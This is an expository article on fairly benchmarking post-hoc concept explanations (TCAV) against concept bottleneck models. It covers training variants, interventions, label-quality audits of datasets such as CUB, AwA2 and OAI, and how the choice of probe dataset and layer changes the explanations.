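# Benchmarking post-hoc and explainable-by-design concept methods fairly: datasets, metrics and reproducibility

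## Two families of concept methods and why comparing them is hard

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. Concept methods explain predictions through attributes that people can name, called concepts. A concept usually has the value 1 if the input has that attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Many older techniques work on raw inputs instead, and for an image classifier they produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. A heat map can show that a prediction depended on the area around a bird's head, but it can't show whether the shape of the bill or the colour of the crown made the difference.

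The field's standard example is bird identification, usually with the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with attributes such as bill shape, wing colour and crown colour. Suppose a neural network identifies a photograph as a black-footed albatross, and an ornithologist wants to know whether the hooked bill influenced that prediction. One option is to search inside the trained network for something that corresponds to a hooked bill. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues call this a post-hoc method in their 2023 survey, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The other option is to build a new network that must predict whether the bill is hooked before it names the species, which they call an explainable-by-design model, or by-design for short.

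### Finding a concept in a finished network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known post-hoc method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the image into a long list of numbers, called its activations. To find "hooked bill" at some layer, an analyst collects photos of hook-billed birds and a set of random photos, runs both sets through the network and records that layer's activations. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the hooked-bill side. The photos need not come from the network's training data, and a small number can be enough. Some of the paper's experiments used 30 images from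 a search engine.

So far this only locates a direction. The network might hold information about bills and make no use of it when it names species, so the rest of the method measures sensitivity. Write $a(x)$ for the activations of photo $x$, $v$ for the CAV (scaled to length 1) and $h_k$ for the score that the remaining layers give to class $k$. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is the directional derivative

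$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

If $S_k(x)$ is positive, a small step towards "hooked bill" raises the albatross score for that photo. The TCAV score is the fraction of albatross photos for which this holds, so a TCAV score of 0.9 means the step raises the albatross score in nine photos out of ten. The TCAV score doesn't measure how large the increase is, because it uses only the sign of $S_k(x)$.

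Kim and colleagues point out that any set of images produces a CAV, even a random set, so a CAV may be meaningless. To guard against this, they retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random photos, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its TCAV scores differ from 0.5. Closely related concepts are also a problem. The CAVs for "black crown" and "brown crown" will probably point in similar directions, so the analyst can train a relative CAV, with brown-crowned birds instead of random photos as the negative examples.

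### Building the concepts into the network

The standard by-design model is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), an older idea that *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived. In a CBM, $x \to c \to y$, a concept predictor $g$ turns the photo $x$ into predicted concepts $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a label predictor $f$ turns those into a species, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. On CUB there are 112 concepts, so the label predictor receives only 112 numbers about each photo. Converting an ordinary network only requires resizing one layer to 112 units and adding a loss term that ties each unit to its own concept.

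Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways.

- In independent training, $g$ learns concepts from photos and $f$ learns species from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only at test time, when $f$ has to cope with imperfect predictions that it never saw in training.
- In sequential training, $g$ comes first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions, so it can adapt to their errors.
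- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The first term penalises wrong species predictions and the second penalises wrong concept predictions, with $\lambda$ weighting the second against the first. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes a black-box baseline, an ordinary network from photo to species. As $\lambda$ grows very large, the model approaches the sequential one. For CUB, Koh and colleagues chose 0.01, the setting with the best species accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high. Their joint model got 19.9% of test photos wrong, against 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential one and 17.5% for the black-box baseline. "CBM" in a results table can mean the independent, sequential or joint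 model, and a joint CBM is underspecified without its $\lambda$ value.

Results also depend on the form of the concept values. A concept unit outputs a logit, which can be any real number. A sigmoid function converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1, called a soft value, and rounding that at 0.5 gives a hard value. When Koh and colleagues fed their joint model's label predictor probabilities instead of logits, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Soft values and logits can also carry information beyond the concept itself, which is called leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats hard values learned separately from the task as leakage-free by definition.

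### Interventions

Unlike an ordinary network, a CBM lets an expert overwrite a wrong concept prediction and rerun the label predictor, which is called an intervention. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak. Changing its size from "medium" to "large" while holding everything else fixed may change the prediction from crow to raven.

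With hard or soft values, the expert corrects a concept by setting it to 0 or 1. Logits have no natural endpoints, so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 5th percentile of its training values if the concept was absent and to the 95th if it was present. They corrected related attributes together, since a person who reports a wing's colour settles "red wing", "black wing" and the rest at once. They left a concept alone if the photo didn't show the relevant body part. The corrections came from the dataset's labels rather than from an ornithologist, which amounts to an expert who never errs.

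Interventions helped the independent models most, which makes sense because their label predictors had trained on true concept values. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a very small $\lambda$ on a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error.

The order of corrections also matters a great deal. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that halving the species error on CUB took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when the most uncertain concept predictions were corrected first. The gap narrowed when concepts were corrected in groups, with random order taking 11 of the 28 groups and uncertainty order taking 7. Comparing how quickly interventions reduce two models' errors therefore requires the same selection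 rule and grouping for both, or the results will partly reflect differences in procedure.

### Methods in between

Several popular methods borrow from both families.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) freezes a trained backbone network, computes a concept activation vector (CAV) for each concept and describes each image by its projections onto those CAVs. A sparse linear layer, with few non-zero weights, then predicts the label from the projections. The concept examples can come from a different dataset, or from text if the backbone is CLIP, a vision-language model that maps images and sentences into one shared space. A hybrid version adds a direct path from the backbone's features to the label to recover lost accuracy.

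Label-free CBMs, introduced in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), need no human concept labels. GPT-3 lists typical features of each class as candidate concepts, CLIP scores how well each training image matches each concept, and a new layer on a frozen backbone learns to reproduce the pattern of those scores. The method then discards concepts that the layer reproduces poorly and fits a sparse linear label predictor on the rest.

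Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed concept embedding models, which are by-design models that represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. The model learns two vectors for each concept, $c^+$ for presence and $c^-$ for absence, and gives the label predictor the mixture $\hat{p}\,c^+ + (1-\hat{p})\,c^-$, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability of the concept. An intervention sets $\hat{p}$ to 1 or 0.

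### Where the surveys place them

In a 2025 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, Poeta and colleagues sort the field into nine categories, split first by whether the user can modify the model. Of the three post-hoc categories, two use labelled concepts, one to relate them to classes and the other to match them to single units of the network, and the third discovers concepts without labels. The other six are by-design: joint training on labelled concepts, "instillation" of concepts from separate data, unsupervised clusters, prototypes (typical examples or parts of them), hybrids of labelled and discovered concepts, and generative methods in which an external model supplies the concepts.

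| Method | Network that the explanation describes | Source of concept labels | Category in Poeta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | The given network, unchanged | Example images that the analyst picks | Post-hoc, supervised, class-concept relations |
| CBM | A newly trained network | Labels on the task's training images | By-design, supervised, joint training |
| Concept embedding model | A newly trained network | Labels on the task's training images | By-design, supervised, joint training |
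| Post-hoc CBM | A frozen backbone with a new output path | A separate labelled set, or text through CLIP | By-design, supervised, instillation |
| Label-free CBM | A frozen backbone with a new output path | GPT-3 for the list, CLIP for the scores | By-design, generative |

Despite its name, the post-hoc CBM is a by-design method. Usage of the term also varies, and *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any bottleneck on a frozen backbone, including label-free ones.

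A newer survey, *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), covers only CBMs. It reviews more than 100 papers, over 80% of which deal only with images, and describes each model by four modules: input, concepts, output and training. Its most useful distinction is between semantics, the choice of concepts and their meanings, and grounding, the link from those concepts to patterns in the data. In the original CBM, human labels supply both. In a label-free CBM, a language model supplies the semantics and a vision-language model the grounding, so a bad explanation can have two separate causes. TCAV falls outside this scheme because it puts no constraint on the network or its training.

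Classifications like these need checking before a benchmark relies on them. In their survey, Knab and colleagues list the label-free CBM as jointly trained. But Oikarinen and colleagues fit the concept layer first and hold it fixed while they fit the final layer, which the survey defines as sequential training.

### What makes the comparison unequal

Suppose a bird-monitoring project already runs a species classifier. TCAV describes that classifier. The project could switch to a CBM trained on the same photos, but the CBM is a different classifier with its own weights and mistakes, so its concept layer is not evidence about how the old classifier worked.

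This changes the meaning of ordinary scores. If a linear probe fails to find "hooked bill" in the old classifier, the classifier may never have learned to represent bills, in which case the failure is a correct finding. But if a CBM predicts "hooked bill" badly, the CBM is defective. Ranking the families by task accuracy favors post-hoc methods, since TCAV leaves every prediction untouched and so loses no accuracy by construction. Ranking them by interventions favors CBMs, since TCAV doesn't support interventions in the CBM sense. Koh and colleagues note that even with a direction that predicts a concept well, it's unclear how to edit the activations so that only that concept changes.

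Post-hoc CBMs have the same problem. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photos in 100 everyday classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured 70.1% accuracy for the original network and 52.0% for the post-hoc CBM built on it. When the two models predict different classes, the CBM's explanation can't explain the original network's prediction.

The label requirements differ just as much. A standard CBM needs concept labels on the training images of the task itself. Yuksekgonul and colleagues needed 50 pairs of images per concept, from any suitable source, and report that a CBM on CUB took 20 times as many annotations to reach similar performance. It isn't obvious whether comparing two such methods on "the same data" should mean using the same images or the same number of annotations.

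Differences in backbone also make accuracies hard to compare across papers. On CUB, the joint CBM of Koh and colleagues reached 80.1% accuracy, the label-free CBM 74.3% and the post-hoc CBM 58.8%. The black-box baselines in the same papers reached 82.5%, 76.7% and 61.2%, so each method lost about 2.4 points against its own baseline. The match is probably a coincidence, but the 21-point spread between the methods mostly reflects the networks they started from. Baselines can differ even when papers report the same backbone. Oikarinen and colleagues state that they took the same CUB network as Yuksekgonul and colleagues, but the two baselines are still 15 points apart.

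Finally, the methods give different kinds of explanation. TCAV describes a statistical tendency across a whole class, for example that moving a layer's activations towards "hooked bill" tends to raise the albatross score. This explanation is wrong if the direction represents something other than hooked bills, such as the open sea behind them. A CBM explains each prediction as following from the listed concepts. Its architecture guarantees that the prediction passed through a unit named "hooked bill", but not that the unit responds to hooked bills and encodes nothing else.

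## Audits of the datasets that carry concept labels

To check whether a unit named "hooked bill" responds to hooked bills, a researcher needs photos correctly labelled for whether the bill is hooked. Few datasets have such labels, since labelling 50 concepts takes about 50 times as much work as labelling one. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted the datasets used in 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020. CUB appears in 72 of the papers, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) in 22, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in 21. The table lists the ten most common datasets and the problems Skirzyński and colleagues flagged in each.

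| Dataset | Task | Examples | Concepts | Papers | Noisy labels | Missing labels | Subjective concepts | No clear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 72 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 37,322 | 85 | 22 | yes | yes | | yes |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 202,599 | 40 | 21 | yes | | yes | yes |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | yes | | yes | |
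| Derm7pt | Melanoma or not | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | | | yes | |
| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | yes | yes | yes | |
| OAI | Severity of knee arthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | could not check | yes | | |
| PH2 | Melanoma or not | 200 | 7 | 4 | | | yes | |
| CEBaB | Restaurant rating | 15,089 | 4 | 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DTD | Material texture | 5,640 | 47 | 4 | | | yes | yes |

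"No clear use" means that correcting a concept would make no evident practical difference. Skirzyński and colleagues give the example of predicting a face's attractiveness from its other attributes. Nine of the ten datasets consist of images. The tenth, CEBaB, consists of restaurant reviews, and its edited versions of them are useful for testing faithfulness.

The flags are yes-or-no, so they don't show how bad each problem is. For CUB, several groups have measured it.

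### How CUB got its labels

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, chose 312 attributes using an online bird identification tool and sorted them into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. For each photo, one worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, labelled the attributes, and five workers marked the positions of the body parts. The dataset gives the median of the five workers' clicks. Wah and colleagues warned in the same report that attribute and part labels contain more errors and more personal judgement than species labels do.

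Koh and colleagues ran into this problem when they built their CBMs. The workers weren't birders, and one might call a belly red where another called it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced each photo's labels with the majority vote across all photos of its species. If more than half of the crow photos have the label "black wings", every crow photo gets that label, even if it doesn't show the wings. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which cut the number of attributes from 312 to 112.

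Many later papers copied this procedure. Shin and colleagues report that the vote improves overall performance but can harm a model's fairness. Koh and colleagues list exceptions to the assumption behind the vote: a branch may hide part of the bird, and in some species males look different from females, or adults from juveniles. When most photos of a species show the brightly coloured male, photos of the female are labelled with the male's colours too.

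The vote also reduces CUB's roughly 1.3 million image-level labels for the 112 attributes to 22,400 separate values, one for each pair of species and attribute.

### Scoring well by recognising the species

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) points out that, after the vote, each species has its own unique list of attributes. A model that recognises a black-footed albatross can therefore get 100% concept accuracy by outputting that species' list, without using any visual information about the bill.

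Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels agree with the original image-level labels on about 82% of image-concept pairs. A model that reproduced the image-level labels perfectly would therefore score about 82% on the standard benchmark, which uses the voted labels. The joint CBM of Koh and colleagues scored 96.9%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that scores far above 82% must come from cues to the species. The exact threshold is debatable because the image-level labels contain the workers' mistakes, and an ornithologist labelling the same photos might agree with the voted labels more often.

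Careless labelling explains only a little of the disagreement. Each CUB label has a certainty score from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). Keeping only the labels with a score of 4 discards about 45% of the pairs and raises agreement from 82% to 84%. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker saw an attribute that the species' list marks as absent, as you would expect if a vote had erased variation within the species. But a confident worker can still be wrong, and the certainty scores can't distinguish such errors from real variation.

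Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the attributes alone identify a species. Of the classifiers they trained on the image-level labels, the best, a small neural network, identified the species correctly in 37.5% of test photos. Guessing would give 0.5%, but published CBMs often exceed 70%. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a network that takes the photo as input can use the precise shade of a wing, while the label only records "brown". Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat their result as a reference point, not a ceiling. With the voted labels, the task would be trivial, because each list of attributes belongs to one species. CUB's 112 attributes form a complete concept set, meaning they hold all the information about the species, only because of the vote.

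This affects intervention experiments too. For body parts visible in the photo, Koh and colleagues took their corrections from the voted labels, so each correction gives the model another entry from the species' list, even if the bird in the photo looks different. Correcting every concept can bring a CBM on CUB to 99.8% species accuracy in an experiment described below. An expert looking at a single photo couldn't supply all of those values. For example, the expert would have to know the species already to give the leg colour of a bird whose legs are under water. Intervention results on CUB therefore probably overstate how much a user's corrections would help.

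Another experiment by Saralajew and colleagues isolates how the labels affect what a model learns. They built a CBM in which each concept score depends on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could see exactly where the evidence for a concept came from. They trained it once on voted labels and once on image-level labels, then checked whether the strongest patch lay near the right body part.

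With voted labels, the patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model had learned to predict body, wing and tail attributes from the head, which is the best clue to the species. With image-level labels, the patch was in the right place for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts, but only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts. Image-level labels therefore made the model rely less on the head, but did not make localisation reliable.

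Researchers competing on headline accuracy have a reason to keep using voted labels, because image-level labels lower a model's reported accuracy. In the same audit, an ordinary joint CBM reached 94.8% concept accuracy and 72.6% species accuracy with voted labels, but 80.2% and 58.2% with image-level labels.

### Two agreement figures that measure different things

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) checked CUB's labels for 17 attributes while preparing a test set of generated bird images. For each attribute, they took the photos of species assigned it by vote and calculated how often the annotator had also marked it in the individual photo. The average was 57.5%, close to the 50% minimum that a simple majority vote over all of a species' photos would allow.

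The same paper gives a "human" accuracy of 79.4% on CUB for the attributes used in SUB. This is higher than the 57.5% because it covers all image-attribute pairs, not just those where the attribute is marked present for the species. Pairs marked absent are far more numerous, and many are easy to agree on. For example, a worker who leaves "pink crown" unticked for a crow agrees with the crow list, and thousands of agreements like this raise the average.

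Calling the CUB figure "human" is also misleading. For their own generated images, Bader and colleagues asked volunteers to identify the attributes, and the volunteers got 94.0% right, but nobody repeated that exercise on CUB photos. The 79.4% is the agreement between the original workers' labels and the majority vote over those same labels. On all 112 attributes, the agreement is 82.5%, which matches the 82% that Saralajew and colleagues found. A model that beats this agreement rate hasn't outperformed people at identifying attributes, and may only be better at reproducing the attributes listed for each species.

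### What happens when researchers add noise

The disagreements in CUB show that its labels are unreliable, but not how much unreliable labels hurt the models trained on them. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* by flipping each concept label with a fixed probability before training.

| Share of labels flipped | CUB concept accuracy | CUB species accuracy | AwA2 concept accuracy | AwA2 species accuracy |
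|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

On CUB, even 10% noise lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points. The drop is less surprising given that, as Koh and colleagues report, the average CUB attribute is absent about nine times as often as it is present. Among 100 photos, such an attribute is present in about 10. Flipping 10% of the labels leaves 9 correct "present" labels and creates 9 false ones, so half of the "present" labels are wrong. At 20% noise, 8 are correct and 18 are false.

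Random label flips do much less harm on AwA2 than on CUB, probably because AwA2 has about 750 photos per species, while CUB's training set has 30. All photos of a species have the same labels before the flips, so the random errors average out when there are enough photos.

Average concept accuracy drops only slightly, but the accuracy of a minority of concepts drops a lot. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if noise reduces its accuracy by more than the average amount, which was true of about 23% of concepts. At 40% noise, the susceptible concepts had an accuracy of 39.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, while the others stayed at 98.6%. The label predictor also relied most on susceptible concepts, which had all five of the largest weights for 189 of the 200 species. A benchmark that reports only the average over concepts would not show either problem.

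Flipping species labels instead of concept labels did little harm. Park and colleagues attribute this to the label predictor, a single linear layer that can't easily memorise wrong labels.

Interventions can't fully repair a model trained on noisy labels. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept, species accuracy reached 99.8% for the model trained without added noise but only 53.1% for the one trained with 40% noise. The model trained without added noise achieved 74.3% even with no corrections. With less noise, a few well-chosen corrections help a lot. At 20% noise, ten corrections raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0% when they targeted the most uncertain concepts, and to 62.1% when they were chosen at random.

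Park and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that steers a model toward weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. On CUB, it added 3.9 points at 20% noise but only 1 point at 40%. It added 4.7 points with no added noise, so much of the benefit may be unrelated to noise.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that mislabelled concepts can reduce performance by 25% in some cases. It also points out that correct labels can become wrong during training, because standard training crops images at random and a crop can remove the beak from an image still labelled "hooked bill".

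The proposed remedy changes the loss function. For each image, the method samples a concept value from the model's own prediction and updates the model only if the sample differs from the label. On average, this multiplies the standard update by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the label, so updates are never larger than under the standard loss. The new loss outperformed the standard one on three datasets, both with and without added noise. However, it offers little protection against a wrong label when $p$ is near zero, because the update then keeps almost its full size.

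Neither result measures how harmful CUB's existing noise is. Random flips do not depend on the photo, whereas real errors cluster around hidden body parts, similar colours and unusual individuals. Park and colleagues tested concept errors that depend on species errors, but they acknowledge that real noise may have more complicated patterns. Their zero-noise condition also uses the voted labels, which conflict with 18% of the image-level labels.

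The experiments also concern by-design models. Label noise should affect a post-hoc method differently, because it can distort a CAV but can't change the predictions of the network under study. A comparison that gives both families the same noisy labels therefore doesn't harm them in the same way.

### AwA2 and CelebA

AwA2 has photos of 50 animal species and 85 attributes such as "stripes", "water" and "domestic". It supplies one attribute list per species, so every photo of a species gets the same labels. CUB has the same weakness after the vote, but AwA2 has no image-level labels to use instead. Some attributes also aren't visible. Nothing in a photo of a cow's head shows that cows are domestic, so a model can only get that concept right by recognising the animal. AwA2 can test whether a method handles many concepts and images, but not whether a concept prediction follows from what a particular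 photo shows.

CelebA has labels for each image but no obvious task, so researchers construct one. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) uses each of the 64 possible combinations of six binary attributes as a class. In a harder version, the class depends on eight attributes, but the model gets labels for only six. This makes CelebA a good test of incomplete concept sets, because the experimenter knows exactly which information is missing.

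A dataset whose classes are computed from its concept labels is a poor test of label noise. If an annotator wrongly labels a face as smiling, the class computed from that label is also wrong, and a model that reproduces both errors gets a perfect score.

Because papers build their own tasks from CelebA, two papers that report results on it may have solved different problems. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds both concepts and classes from the eight most balanced attributes. The same problem now affects the species datasets. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) uses reduced versions of AwA2 and CUB, and its incomplete CUB keeps only seven groups of attributes, including bill shape, head pattern and breast colour. Deleting concepts from CUB is a reasonable way to study incompleteness, but the remaining attributes still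 have labels set by vote.

### Medical datasets

Correcting a concept has an obvious purpose in medicine, and Skirzyński and colleagues don't flag any of the five medical datasets for lacking a clear use. The labels have other problems, which depend on who made them.

Derm7pt and PH2 contain skin images labelled with seven dermoscopic patterns, such as a pigment network, that doctors use to recognise melanoma. Skirzyński and colleagues flag these labels only as subjective. The two datasets suit tests of whether a model uses a short list of clinical signs sensibly, but they are small. If a researcher holds out a fifth of PH2's 200 images for testing, each image accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. SkinCon is larger and has 48 concepts, so it is better for testing a broad vocabulary. Domain experts labelled it, but Skirzyński and colleagues flag its labels as noisy and subjective.

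CheXpert takes its labels for chest x-rays from radiologists' written reports. A report may not mention a finding, which can mean that the finding was absent or that the radiologist had no reason to comment. With more than 224,000 images, CheXpert is large enough to test methods at scale, as long as the evaluation doesn't silently count "not mentioned" as "absent".

OAI, the knee x-ray dataset from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, is the best documented of the five, thanks to Koh and colleagues' appendix. Two expert readers graded each x-ray's overall severity and joint space narrowing, and a third settled certain kinds of disagreement. One reader assessed each of the other concepts, such as bone spurs. Two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels, so a model can't get every concept right by predicting the grade and assigning a fixed set of labels to it. OAI is a better test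 of concept prediction than CUB in that respect.

Its missing values are easy to misread, however. The Initiative assessed most of the concepts only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zeros for everyone else, so a zero can mean either that a reader found nothing or that nobody looked. Since the grade determined who got the full assessment, the pattern of zeros also contains information about the grade. The concepts couldn't separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, and Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. They also dropped eight of the 18 concepts because at least 95% of the training x-rays didn't show them.

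### Broden and datasets with labelled parts

Broden, the usual probe dataset for post-hoc methods, is missing from the count of 123 papers because that count covers CBMs. It merges several older image collections, including DTD, and has labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, many of them pixel by pixel. Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew on it for the concepts in their post-hoc CBMs on CIFAR.

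Researchers can use Broden to test whether a trained network represents "wheel" or "striped", and whether a unit responds in the right part of the image. Broden has no single prediction task that its concepts explain, so researchers can't use it to test whether a set of concepts is complete, and it isn't a natural training set for a standard CBM. Replacing it with another probe dataset can also change a post-hoc explanation (see the next section).

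Other datasets combine a task with concepts that can be located in the image. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two of them, MonuMAI and PartImageNet++. MonuMAI has 908 photos of monuments in four classes, with 15 architectural features as concepts. PartImageNet++ adds outlines of object parts, such as a tail or a wheel, to photos from ImageNet, a large collection used to train many vision networks. With outlines, researchers can apply the same localisation test to both families of methods by checking whether the evidence for "wheel" comes from the wheel. Researchers can also avoid labelling errors by generating the data, as Skirzyński and colleagues do with drawings of robots and Sudoku boards, though the result is somewhat less realistic.

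### What a shared dataset should document

The problems above suggest a short list of facts that a dataset for comparing the two families should come with.

- Who made the labels, including how many people judged each concept, what expertise they had and how they settled disagreements. OAI's documentation gives different answers for different concepts, so one statement for the whole dataset isn't enough.
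- Whether each label describes an image or a class. If the dataset's makers took a vote, they should publish the labels from before and after it, under different names. At present "CUB" can mean 312 attributes or 112.
- How certain the labellers were. CUB's original release records this for every label, but the binary labels that most CBMs train on omit it.
- Why a value is missing. "Not visible", "not mentioned" and "not assessed" need their own codes, separate from zero.
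- Which examples belong to the training, validation and test sets. CUB has 5,994 official training photos and 5,794 test photos but no validation set, so Koh and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the training photos. For medical data, the split should be by patient, as it was in their OAI experiments, because otherwise x-rays of the same knee can end up on both sides.
- Any overlap with common pretraining data. Caltech warns on its download page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have seen some of CUB's test photos. Both families usually start from such networks.
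- The licence and the terms of access. Caltech's page asks users to cite the technical report but names no licence, although the photos came from Flickr. OAI requires an application, and Koh and colleagues couldn't redistribute the x-rays with their code. A benchmark that includes OAI has to publish its processing scripts and split lists instead, so that each approved user can rebuild the same dataset.

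## Experiments on the choice of probe images and concept lists

Even with accurate labels, an analyst must decide which labelled images to use and which concepts to look for. Either decision can change an explanation while the network and the method stay the same. The choice of images matters most for post-hoc methods, which locate concepts with a probe dataset, a set of concept-labelled images that usually comes from outside the network's training data. The choice of concepts matters most for bottleneck models, because the label predictor uses only those concepts as input.

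### One network, two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same network with two different probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). The network sorts photos into the 365 scene types of the Places365 dataset, such as "bedroom" and "corn field". Both probe datasets belong to Broden and have labels for objects and their parts, so they look interchangeable.

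The explanations of a network changed with the probe dataset. A simple method that predicts the network's output from the concept labels explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also one of the main concepts for "corn field".

NetDissect, which names a neuron after the concept that activates it most strongly, named 123 neurons with both ADE20k and Pascal. The two names were very different for 60 neurons according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its appendix. For example, neuron 239 was a "pool table" neuron with ADE20k and a "horse" neuron with Pascal. Two such names could both be correct if the neuron responds to two unrelated things, but only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both of their concepts.

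For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs for the same 32 concepts on each dataset. The vectors separated their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal (chance is 50%). But the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

Two vectors with a low cosine can still represent the same concept. Activations contain many correlated numbers, so two classifiers can rely on different ones and still classify most images the same way. Two CAVs trained on different halves of ADE20k might also have a fairly low cosine, so a benchmark should measure that cosine for reference. But the direction matters for TCAV, because the albatross score can rise along one "hooked bill" vector and fall along another, even if both vectors identify hooked bills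 equally well.

The likely cause is that the two datasets contain different kinds of pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend probe images that resemble the network's training images. To check the resemblance, they suggest keeping the network's features, resetting its final layer, and retraining that layer on the probe images to imitate the network's original predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7% of the original predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. An explanation built only from labelled concepts has less information than the full features, so these figures are a rough upper limit on how many predictions it can account for. For a CBM on CUB, where the probe and training photos come from the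 same collection, the figure was 89.3%.

### Layers, negative examples and position

TCAV results can vary even when the probe dataset is fixed. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained CAVs for "striped" at several layers of an ImageNet classifier. All the CAVs were over 96% accurate. At a late layer, TCAV suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, but at earlier layers it suggested that stripes made no difference.

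There is a mathematical reason to expect such conflicts. Moving activations along a CAV at one layer has the same effect as moving them along a CAV at a later layer, for every input, only if the layers in between compute the sum of a linear function and a function that is periodic along the first CAV, which is unlikely in a trained network. To see how often the conflicts affect conclusions, Nicolson and colleagues scored agreement between layers from 0 (an even split over whether the concept helps or hurts the class) to 1 (full agreement). The average over 6 classes and 16 concepts was 0.87, but 14% of the scores were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest in those cases.

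A CAV can also encode a second concept, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They generated images of coloured, patterned shapes and trained networks to recognise, among other classes, "striped triangles". When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" got high TCAV scores. When only triangles could be red, "red" got a high score too. Yet the network recognised striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to have relied on colour. It could still have relied slightly on red without this changing any decision, and TCAV would detect even a slight effect because it counts only the effect's sign, not its size.

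The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for a melanoma classifier on the dermoscopic patterns labelled in Derm7pt. The CAVs were only 50–65% accurate with random skin images as negatives. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the pattern, but CAVs for opposite concepts became similar. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, probably because the two used the same negative images.

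Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could support an interpretation. This is worrying because many of the resulting TCAV scores were consistent across layers and medically plausible, with irregular patterns pointing towards melanoma, so an analyst who checked only the scores would have had no reason to doubt them.

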